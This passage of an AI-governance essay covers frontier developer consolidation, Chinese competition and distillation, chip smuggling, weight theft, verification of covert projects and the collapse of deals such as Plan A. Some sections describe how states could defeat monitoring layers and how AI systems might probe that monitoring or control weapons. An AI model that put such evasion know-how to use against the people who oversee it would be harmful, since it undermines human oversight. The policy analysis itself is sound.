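| August 2026 | SpaceX bought Cursor | $60 billion | Made a coding tool and models for it |

The largest deals, which combined xAI with X and SpaceX, did not reduce the number of frontier developers. Elon Musk already controlled all three companies, and neither X nor SpaceX was training frontier models. After the SpaceX deal, xAI kept training models as SpaceXAI. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reports that the deal created a company valued at $1.25 trillion. Asplund (2026), in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, writes that the purchase gave xAI's investors a way to sell their shares once SpaceX went public.

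Scale AI supplied frontier developers and Windsurf used their models, but neither competed with those models. Only the first three deals in the table weakened a developer that had been training its own large general models. Of those three developers, Inflection was probably the closest to the frontier. The CMA found that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was broadly as capable as many of its competitors at the time of the deal.

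### Companies that gave up

Adept said in June 2024 that it would have had to devote much of its attention to raising money to keep training its own large models. Character.AI gradually stopped building large models after Google hired its founders, and instead adapted other developers' models for its chatbots.

Aleph Alpha, a German company founded in 2019 that many Germans had hoped would rival OpenAI, stopped developing frontier models without an acqui-hire. In late 2023 it announced a funding round of over $500 million, though part of that was research and business commitments, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. OpenAI spent about ten times that amount on compute for research and development in 2024. That year Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, concluded that a European language model was not enough of a business, and the company turned to software that helps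 firms and governments use AI.

In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere announced that it would absorb Aleph Alpha. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) report that Cohere's shareholders would get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. Neither company was at the frontier, but together they might get closer to it. Sacra reports that by October Cohere was seeking to raise up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, with the Canadian government among the new investors. A merger of two companies that have fallen behind could add a frontier developer, particularly when governments are paying for a domestic one.

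### The new developers

Musk founded xAI in 2023. Moonshot and DeepSeek started in China the same year, DeepSeek as an offshoot of a hedge fund. Both were still training new models in October 2026. That month, reports accused them of using outputs from OpenAI's best model in that training, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026).

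People who left the leading developers founded other new companies. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that summer. Neither company had released a frontier model by the end of 2025, so outsiders could not tell how close either was to having one.

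The leading companies have hired some of these founders back. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025, and two of Murati's co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. But senior staff keep leaving. In December 2026 Google's former chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and other former senior employees announced Discovery Loop, which had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. It aims to speed up science with AI and may never train a frontier model. Still, investors will evidently invest over a billion dollars in a famous researcher's new company, so hiring a rival's team does not keep its members out of competition for long.

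### How many frontier developers there are

The table below compares each developer with the best model released by that time, and treats laboratories with the same owner as one developer. A fixed compute threshold is not useful for comparing these years. Epoch AI identifies GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first model above 10^25 FLOP, so a count using that threshold would start at zero.

| Date | Roughly level with the best model | Up to about half a year behind, or with the chips to catch up | Total |
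|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Meta | 4 |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Z.ai | 11 |
| December 2026 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Meta, SpaceXAI and the same six Chinese developers | 11 |

The count for 2023 is the least certain. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model but not yet released it, and Meta did not publish a competitive model until February. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4, so it may have been the only frontier developer if developers are judged against unreleased models. The later counts could be too low because Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also train large models.

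Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. This doesn't affect the table because Google already owned both, but it is the closest thing to a merger between frontier developers in these years.

The same group of developers has been at the top for four years, though the leader within it has changed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set the first records on Epoch AI's capability index after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and Anthropic shared the lead in November 2026. Nearly all the change has been among the followers. Seven developers joined them, of which only xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot were new companies, while the other four were existing companies that caught up.

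### Did the deals prevent any attempts?

An acqui-hire removes one board that could have decided to make a critical attempt, but it leaves the researchers in the industry and usually gives them more chips. Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, went on to lead AI at Meta. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, became a technical leader of Google's Gemini models. When Cursor joined SpaceX, it announced that it would have the compute to build stronger models and cited Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early result (Cursor, 2026).

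The Inflection deal may even have left the number of deciders unchanged, with Microsoft taking Inflection's place. In early 2024 Microsoft depended mainly on OpenAI for its best models. The CMA concluded that the deal had in substance transferred Inflection's ability to develop such models to Microsoft, and in 2025 Suleyman's team released a large model it had trained itself. Microsoft can afford far more chips than Inflection could, so it is also more likely to reach a critical attempt.

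An acqui-hire can easily cancel the small reduction in risk from losing a start-up. Suppose five developers each make one attempt with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a start-up has a 20% chance of getting far enough to make a sixth attempt with the same risk. The total risk is 42.1%, and it falls to 41.0% if the start-up closes. But if one of the five hires the start-up's team, moves faster and spends less time on safety, the benefit disappears once that developer's own risk rises from 10% to 11.8%. The hired researchers could also make the developer safer, especially if they specialised in safety, but in acqui-hires companies have mostly paid for people who make models more capable.

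### Would it help if the leaders merged?

AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that mergers between leading AI companies would make it easier to slow down, because a safety-conscious company with a clear lead would not have to race. AI Impacts is unsure whether developers' incentives amount to a race. But companies that believe they are racing may speed up anyway, and having fewer competitors would make them less likely to believe this.

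The argument applies only to horizontal integration, in which competitors combine. AI Impacts opposes vertical integration, in which one company takes over its suppliers or customers. It imagines an industry with one chipmaker, one company that maintains operating systems, one that collects training data, one that trains base models and one that fine-tunes them. None could stop AI development completely, but any could slow it by withholding its work, because the others would have no alternative supplier. If a single company did all five jobs, slowing development would depend on that company's caution.

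Suppose each of the five companies had an independent 20% chance of recognising a danger and acting on it. The chance that at least one would act is 67%, compared with 20% for a single integrated company. The real advantage would be smaller, because all five would earn their money from the same boom and would probably be similarly optimistic about it.

Most deals since 2023 have run counter to what AI Impacts wants. The three leaders remain separate, while Meta bought a stake in a supplier of training data and SpaceX now combines data centres, frontier models, a social network and a coding tool. SpaceXAI therefore depends less on outsiders who might refuse to help it. The Groq deal comes closer to what AI Impacts wants because it strengthened Nvidia, a dominant chipmaker that could in principle slow every developer that relies on its chips, though Nvidia has shown little wish to do so.

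Gan's model of racing supports the proposal, but in Polborn's model, a merger that left two companies in the lead could be worse than no merger. Even if all three leaders merged, eight developers would be not far behind, six of them in China.

Antitrust law is also a serious obstacle. AI Impacts notes that regulators generally accept vertical mergers more readily than horizontal ones, because they assume that faster progress and lower prices are good. Ferguson has already questioned the sincerity of AI companies that want an exemption just to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A merger between two of the leaders would remove far more competition than such an agreement.

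## Developers outside the regime: foreign, covert and illicit

A merger or a licensing law restrains only the developers it covers. Suppose a country replaces its AI companies with one careful project, whose single critical attempt carries a 3% risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that somebody else makes a hidden attempt, in a hurry and without outside advice, and that such an attempt has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe from a hidden attempt is then 10%, and the combined risk is 1 − 0.97 × 0.90, or about 13%.

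Most of that risk comes from the outsider. If the careful project cut its own risk to 1%, the total would still be 11%, whereas halving the chance of a hidden attempt would bring it down to 8%. A government that has already consolidated its own industry may therefore reduce the total risk more by stopping outsiders than by making its own project safer.

Outsiders can be foreign companies working openly under another government's laws, buyers of smuggled chips or stolen models, or states that secretly break an agreement.

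### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Six of the eleven developers at or near the frontier are Chinese, and estimates of how far they trail the Americans vary widely. In spring 2026 the American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). But by early December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and ranked twelfth, according to 祁's *美国大模型为何再度领先* (2026).

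Much of the disagreement comes from the tests. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version. 祁, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the new version exposes a gap that earlier benchmarks missed. That seems likely, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. Kimi K3 also did much worse at exploiting software flaws than at coding, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, though CAISI estimated that ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

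A careful project's lead over other developers limits how long it can wait. If an American project reached a dangerous level of capability and spent a year on safety before going further, a developer eight months behind would reach the same level four months before that year ended. The American project could wait longer if its followers depend on copying it, because they would have nothing new to copy while it paused.

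American sanctions on one or two companies would probably not reduce the number of Chinese deciders for long. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes a changing group of dozens of strong developers. Only the Chinese government could consolidate them.

### What the export controls achieve

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China still can't make frontier chips at the scale it wants. The committee attributed China's weaker chips, dependence on foreign cloud services and lagging models to weaknesses in chipmaking equipment.

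Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. That is only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. Like other limits on chips, the controls therefore probably hold back pioneers more than imitators. Chinese companies can generally still rent computing capacity abroad.

Anthropic (2026) wants tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation. It hopes these would give democracies a commanding lead by 2028, and fears a close race without them. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, but the argument doesn't depend on the company's motives. Whether the leader would use a longer lead to slow down matters more for critical attempts.

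### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe that these companies have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of their strategy.

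The agencies accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, so if they are right, some of the leader's abilities reached a competitor in under two months.

Some of the details look less reliable. The agencies list Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but xAI released Grok 4 about six months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

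In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as baseless in fact and law. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and pointed out that American companies had reported distilling Chinese models. It accused Washington of seeking a monopoly and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. It also offered to discuss the issue in planned talks between the two governments. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to the Associated Press (2026).

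Distillation is common, as the ministry says, but that doesn't address the charge that these companies broke American developers' terms of use and bypassed their regional restrictions. The legal question matters less for consolidation than how quickly capabilities spread.

On the day of the advisory, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. This may be true of a company that only copies, but a company could also use distillation to catch up and then improve its model through its own reinforcement learning. And a critical attempt can be catastrophic even if somebody else made one first. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued more cautiously in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at blocking distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China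 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Just Security notes that distillers also avoid the safety costs the original developer paid. A copy could therefore have most of a model's abilities and few of its safeguards.

The agencies advised American companies to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find and subtly alter the answers their models give suspected distillers. Bessent had already threatened sanctions in July, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A centralised project that didn't depend on customers could go further and keep its best model to itself, since nobody can distil a model they can't query. This would be much harder for companies that depend on sales.

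### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling grew from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, which gave about 700,000. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000.

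In the largest smuggling case on Epoch AI's list, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a company that sent them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived. In one of the smallest cases, a student carried six chips into the country. Many of the allegations on the list remain unproven.

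The number of chips each buyer holds matters more than the total. One seller told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. If these were H100s, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 2.7 years on 300 chips and five months on 2,000. If one developer had all 141,000 H100-equivalents from the Supermicro case, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three weeks. Small purchases therefore mostly help imitators, but a few large ones could create another frontier developer.

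### Stolen weights

Training a frontier model takes a data centre, but its weights would fit on a few disks. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten could hold the weights, and a thief could run the model with a few more. A regime that monitored only large training runs would not detect a stolen model running on so few chips.

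The thief would also avoid paying for the training run and the research behind it. One theft of a sufficiently capable model could therefore add a decider who would never have reached the frontier alone.

Outsiders know little about how often AI secrets are stolen, because companies and intelligence services have few reasons to publicise a theft. Prosecutions reveal only some cases. In 2024, for example, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

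*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines the security of AI developers' staff, hardware and software suppliers, and networks, as well as the signals their equipment gives off. A developer could do well in most of these areas and still have its model stolen through the weakest one.

One defence is to make the data centre's outside connection very slow. At 10,000 bits a second, copying 800 gigabytes would take 20 years. But the connection could then carry only about 1,250 characters of text a second for all users combined, which might suit a closed research project but would ruin a company that serves millions of customers.

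### How inspectors would look for a covert project

A covert project is a frontier AI project hidden from the authorities that enforce a regime. Advisers to the United Nations consider computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier developers can't do without it (United Nations, *Verification of Frontier AI*, 2025). Inspectors would need to establish what known data centres are doing and whether unknown ones exist (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025).

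Inspectors would start by counting chips. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record how many leave and follow them through sales and customs records. Suppose the factories have made 10 million chips and inspectors find 9.8 million in declared data centres. The missing 200,000 have broken, been lost or gone somewhere secret. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also suggests chips that automatically report their location.

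A site's electricity use provides a second estimate of how many chips it has. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site with 60,000 declared chips should draw about 84 megawatts. A reading of 140 megawatts would suggest another 40,000 undeclared chips. Power use also helps to find undeclared sites, because large data centres release heat that satellites can detect. Wasil and colleagues caution that current power-based estimates may reveal only large violations.

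A declared data centre could still carry out a forbidden training run. To detect one, inspectors could record the data passing between chips and rerun parts of the declared work on computers both sides trust, to check that the results match. They would also compare the total computing in the declared jobs with the amount implied by the site's power use. A large difference would mean the operator had not declared all of its computing.

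The remaining checks rely on people. Inspectors could interview staff, governments could use their intelligence services, and whistleblowers could report violations. Wasil and colleagues cite the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. A state hiding a military project could threaten its staff far more severely than a bank can, so money alone might not persuade them to report it.

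Inspectors would have to expect a determined state to disguise sites, falsify records and keep its staff quiet. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. If each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a covert project, the six together would have a 95% chance. If the state defeated the three that rely on people, the chance would fall to 78%.

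Those numbers are only illustrative, and the technical layers aren't ready. Baker and colleagues think it will probably be possible to circumvent them until engineers make substantial progress, whereas governments could set up the layers that rely on people fairly soon. Their proposals also cover only work that uses thousands of chips for months. Smaller systems are harder to cover, and Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

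### How much could a state hide?

The most detailed estimates were made for Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, explains how the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from chip companies would lead to most of the rest.

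Alexander sometimes applies the 98.5% to all the world's chips and sometimes only to China's. China had roughly 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the remaining 1.5% of its chips would be about 0.13% of the world total, rather than 1.5%.

The team's other figures also look inconsistent, mainly because they measure different things. The plan's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, which makes it possible to compare them:

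| Estimate | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that the governments couldn't locate, if the 98.5% applies worldwide | 1.5% | 3 million |
| What China could divert without giving the United States clear evidence (80% interval) | 0.1–1.4% | 200,000–2.8 million |
| Median for a competent Chinese diversion | 0.5% | 1 million |
| Median quoted when the plan came out, before allowing for detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
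| Covert project in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |

The medians of 1 million and 1.5 million would agree if the world had 300 million H100-equivalents, so the team may have calculated them for different dates. The 500,000 figure is an assumption about one possible project, not another median. All three figures are within the team's 80% interval.

Past smuggling gives some reason to doubt that the leak would be so small. The 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 were about 3% of world compute, six times the team's median estimate of the leak. But under Plan A both governments would control the chip factories and inspect each other's data centres, which export controls don't provide for. The same number of chips would be only 0.3% of the stock in 2029. The smuggled chips would still be among the hardest to find, because their sales records often end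 with a front company.

One of the plan's authors estimates a roughly 20% chance that, in the first ten years, a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other side to act. If half of those cases ended in catastrophe, covert projects would add 10 percentage points to the risk, as the hidden attempt did for the careful project. Alexander reports that a project with the hidden 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both figures are estimates, and both can be right if a decade is typical and some projects are faster.

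A small share of world compute can still be a large amount. A project with 500,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents would have about as many as SpaceXAI or Meta was using at the end of 2025. Whether it could make a critical attempt would depend largely on its algorithms.

### Why leaked algorithms matter

Chip inspections don't stop a covert project from learning better training methods from published papers. Suppose legal developers stop at a ceiling that they reached with 200 times a covert project's compute. The covert project can match them once better algorithms have cut the compute needed by a factor of 200. That takes just under five years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or 13 years if it grows 1.5-fold each year. Plan A would therefore slow research on algorithms and have legal developers improve their models mainly by adding chips.

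The plan's wish to make research public works against this. One of its authors estimated how much progress covert projects could use under three levels of secrecy, assuming that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. Progress from compute leaks only when somebody steals the weights:

| Arrangement | Leak from algorithms and data | Leak from stolen weights | Total usable by covert projects |
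|---|---|---|---|
| All training code and algorithms are public | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Auditors publish only agreed safety information | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Developers reveal almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out the plan, one reader argued that slower research might still produce an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted to limit advanced research to people with security clearances and make it a crime to share the results. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the developers' safety claims. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of such an algorithm, and each could then use it in secret.

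The danger from small covert projects depends on whether there is an algorithm that can produce advanced AI with little compute. One reader estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, which would leave small projects unable to use most of it. Another noted that, by a common estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as one H100. If researchers found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, a million hidden chips would be far too many to tolerate. Secrecy may delay that discovery, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the legal developers are safe.

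### Training across many sites

Frontier developers have usually trained their models in very large data centres because the chips need to exchange data constantly. In distributed training, chips at several sites work on the same model and exchange updates less often, which usually makes training somewhat less efficient. Distributed training suits reinforcement learning better than pretraining, because separate copies of a model can attempt different tasks with little communication between them.

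Hidden data centres are harder to find when a developer spreads its computing across several small sites, which attract less attention than one large one. Wasil and colleagues list this among the main limits of monitoring from outside. A developer could also use small sites to avoid a law that applied only to data centres above a certain size.

Spreading a project across many sites does not remove its chips from the factory's records. A project that needs 500,000 H100-equivalents has to obtain all of them however many buildings it uses, so distribution makes chip counting more important than satellites and power readings. Distribution also involves more staff and suppliers. If each site had an independent 1% chance of exposure each year, a project with one site would probably stay hidden for decades, while one with 50 sites would have a 39% chance of exposure in the first year.

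Chip counting works only while a dangerous project needs many advanced chips. MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would leave little room for distributed training, but inspectors would have to find very small collections of chips. Alexander thinks chips and algorithms may eventually improve until academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. He thinks governments that don't trust each other could then no longer reach agreements, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

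## What happens if the regime collapses

Even without a covert project, the regime can fail if a government openly withdraws, stops complying, or comes under a leader who would rather race. Developers would then continue from wherever the regime had left them, which could be more dangerous than where they started.

### Capability overhang and breakout time

A capability overhang is a stock of chips, algorithms or knowledge that builds up unused under restrictions and allows a sudden jump in capabilities once the restrictions end. Technologies can also spread suddenly without restrictions if their ingredients are already in place. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because offices and homes already had computers and modems.

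Chips build up if factories keep making them while the rules limit what developers may train, and algorithms build up if researchers keep finding better methods that nobody may use. The number of companies and countries able to make a critical attempt can also grow. If each has an independent 2% chance of breaking the rules in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 6% with three such parties and 45% with thirty.

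Breakout means quickly exceeding agreed limits before others can detect it and respond. In nuclear arms control, breakout time usually means how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb after deciding to build it. Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to lengthen this from two or three months to at least a year, giving other governments time to react. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran resumed enriching beyond the deal's limits, and by 2023 an American official put its breakout time at about 12 days.

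For AI, breakout time is the time between a forbidden training run or research effort and a lead that nobody can reverse. A regime is secure only if its members can detect and stop a breakout within that time.

### Davidson's "dry tinder"

Davidson applied this test to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal in 2029 that would delay superintelligence until 2040. His *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, which Forethought published in July 2026, compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying the fire. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster.

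A collapse could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. It would be driven mostly by the chips accumulated before the collapse. Plan A would hold back algorithmic progress from about 2030 but let developers keep adding chips. In its scenario, the world's stock of chips grows about fivefold a year at first and more slowly from 2034. Davidson calculates that the stock would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040.

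The plan's authors estimate that each tenfold increase in chips would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so it gives a speed-up of 5 × 5 = 25. If the explosion would have taken a year with the chips of 2030, it shrinks as follows:

| When the deal collapses | Chips compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
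| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

These results depend heavily on the estimate of five. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, the explosion would take about three months in 2033 and 23 days in 2040.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that extra chips can't shorten every step. Researchers have to wait a week for a week-long experiment, however many chips they own. If 5% of the year's work were of this kind, the explosion would take at least 18 days, and about 19 days in 2040 instead of 14 hours. The objection makes the 14-hour figure implausible, but 19 days is still very little time for governments to detect a breach, agree on what it means and act.

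The overhang would include algorithms as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and a consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could apply all the forbidden algorithms at once. Dozens of companies would also have reached the frontier by then.

Davidson concludes that if the deal ended openly, the race that followed would be faster and more dangerous than the one it had interrupted. Davidson also concludes that the overhang might cause the deal to end, since a government that thought a rival could reach superintelligence within a week would be tempted to move first.

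### Mutually assured compute destruction

The plan addresses this danger through mutually assured compute destruction. This is a planned version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the stand-off Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which states deter each other by threatening sabotage.

Each country would put the data centres it built under the deal within its rival's reach, with American ones in Mongolia, which borders China, and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the rival. If one side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres. Both countries would then rely on smaller reserves of chips in "cold storage", divided roughly as the world's chips had been before the deal.

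Davidson first questions whether a breach would be detected quickly enough. If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the offender might have copied its model weights and new algorithms somewhere safe. A country planning a breach could use millions of AI systems as capable as human experts to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that all AI systems should refuse such work, but admits that the people who maintain the monitoring also need to study its weaknesses.

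He also doubts that the other side could destroy the chips in time. The offender could disrupt its rival's armed forces, fly in troops to defend its data centres and secretly disable the chips' shutdown mechanism. Banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres would help. A third strong party would complicate the arrangement. If Europe reached the frontier and put some of its data centres near the United States and others near China, the United States could no longer stop Europe without China's help.

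He worries most about whether a government would be willing to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. Similarly, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because it would lose its own in Canada. It would also fall further behind. In the plan's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's chips and China 20%, but their shares of the reserves are 80% and 8%. Carrying out the threat would therefore increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one.

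The other side would have to destroy the offender's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, because the offender could otherwise use the robots to rebuild the factories and the factories to soon replace the chips. By then, the factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Suppose China's leaders considered that loss a fifth as bad as a global catastrophe. They should accept it only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 20 percentage points, so leaders who put that chance at 10% would not carry out the threat.

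Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could instead decide to bomb data centres, without human approval, when they detected a breach. That would make the threat more credible, but a system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would have about a 10% chance of at least one in a decade. This arrangement would also give AI systems control of weapons, although the plan is meant to keep people in charge.

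### The authors' reply and other objections

Davidson had raised the problem in comments on a draft of Plan A, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* describes his criticism as constructive. One of the plan's authors agrees that leftover chips could easily make a failed deal riskier than no slowdown, so he considers it essential to prepare to destroy them. He still wants more chips, because governments can watch and guard them, whereas algorithms leak. Extra chips would also let developers use safer methods that need more compute.

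He defends the choice of Mongolia and Canada by arguing that neither owner could hold its data centres there against an attack. An owner under attack would destroy its chips as it left to keep the rival from seizing them, so nobody would need to bomb the data centres. This partly answers the doubt about speed, but it doesn't explain why China would start the process when it has so much to lose.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that exposed data centres could make a crisis worse. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles are likely to survive a first strike, so their owner can wait. But the owner of a vulnerable data centre has to use it before losing it, and a rival may want to seize it early.

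Another critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying chips. A government that suspected a minor violation might then have to choose between ignoring it and wrecking both economies, and would probably ignore it.

The scheme would work as a stopping rule, which is an attraction for people worried about critical attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who thinks the scheme would let any one of two to five parties trigger a "global compute winter". Buterin prefers this to arrangements that let a few powers disable others while exempting themselves.

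Neither side would need to threaten the other if both wanted the deal to last. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Friedman accepts that both could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but thinks a shared fear doesn't determine which country keeps the lead. Monitoring can show whether a country has broken an agreement, but it can't give that country a reason to stay once its leaders or relative power have changed.

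### How likely a breakdown is

The plan puts the chance that the deal would break down or seriously decline within ten years at about 50%, a figure Friedman cites as roughly 48%. One of the plan's authors estimates 35–40% for the first five years, with about half of that from complete collapse and half from a deal that survives but stops working well.

If both estimates are right, most of the danger comes early, and a deal that survived its first five years would have only a 17–23% chance of failing in the next five. This fits the same author's guess that better AI would help stabilise the deal, though he isn't confident. For the same reason, he guesses that a complete halt to AI development would be less stable than Plan A.

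Past agreements give some idea of how long such deals last. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of warships, and Japan gave notice about twelve years later that it would leave. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, came into force in 2011, and Russia suspended its participation about twelve years later. The United States stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for 30 years but in the Iran deal for three. Only one of the four failed within ten years, so a 50% chance of failure in that time looks slightly pessimistic. But AI changes much faster than warships or missiles did, and four famous treaties are a small and unrepresentative sample.

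### What the naval and nuclear treaties left behind

In 1934, while the Washington treaty was still in force, Japan's navy began designing the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. The treaty expired at the end of 1936, and Japan started building the ship in November 1937. The finished plans were an overhang, much like a stock of forbidden algorithms. But the *Yamato* took four years to build, which gave other navies time to respond, whereas a company that already had the chips could start using a forbidden algorithm almost at once.

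The Atlantic Council (2026) describes New START as a "hollow shell" from Russia's suspension until the treaty expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026), the United States and Russia could now increase their deployed strategic weapons for the first time in more than 35 years. They could also stay within the old limits informally, but the Arms Control Association's *Life After New START* calls this an unstable equilibrium because almost any disturbance could lead one of them to abandon the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warned that without a new agreement, both sides would plan for the worst and know less about each other's weapons.

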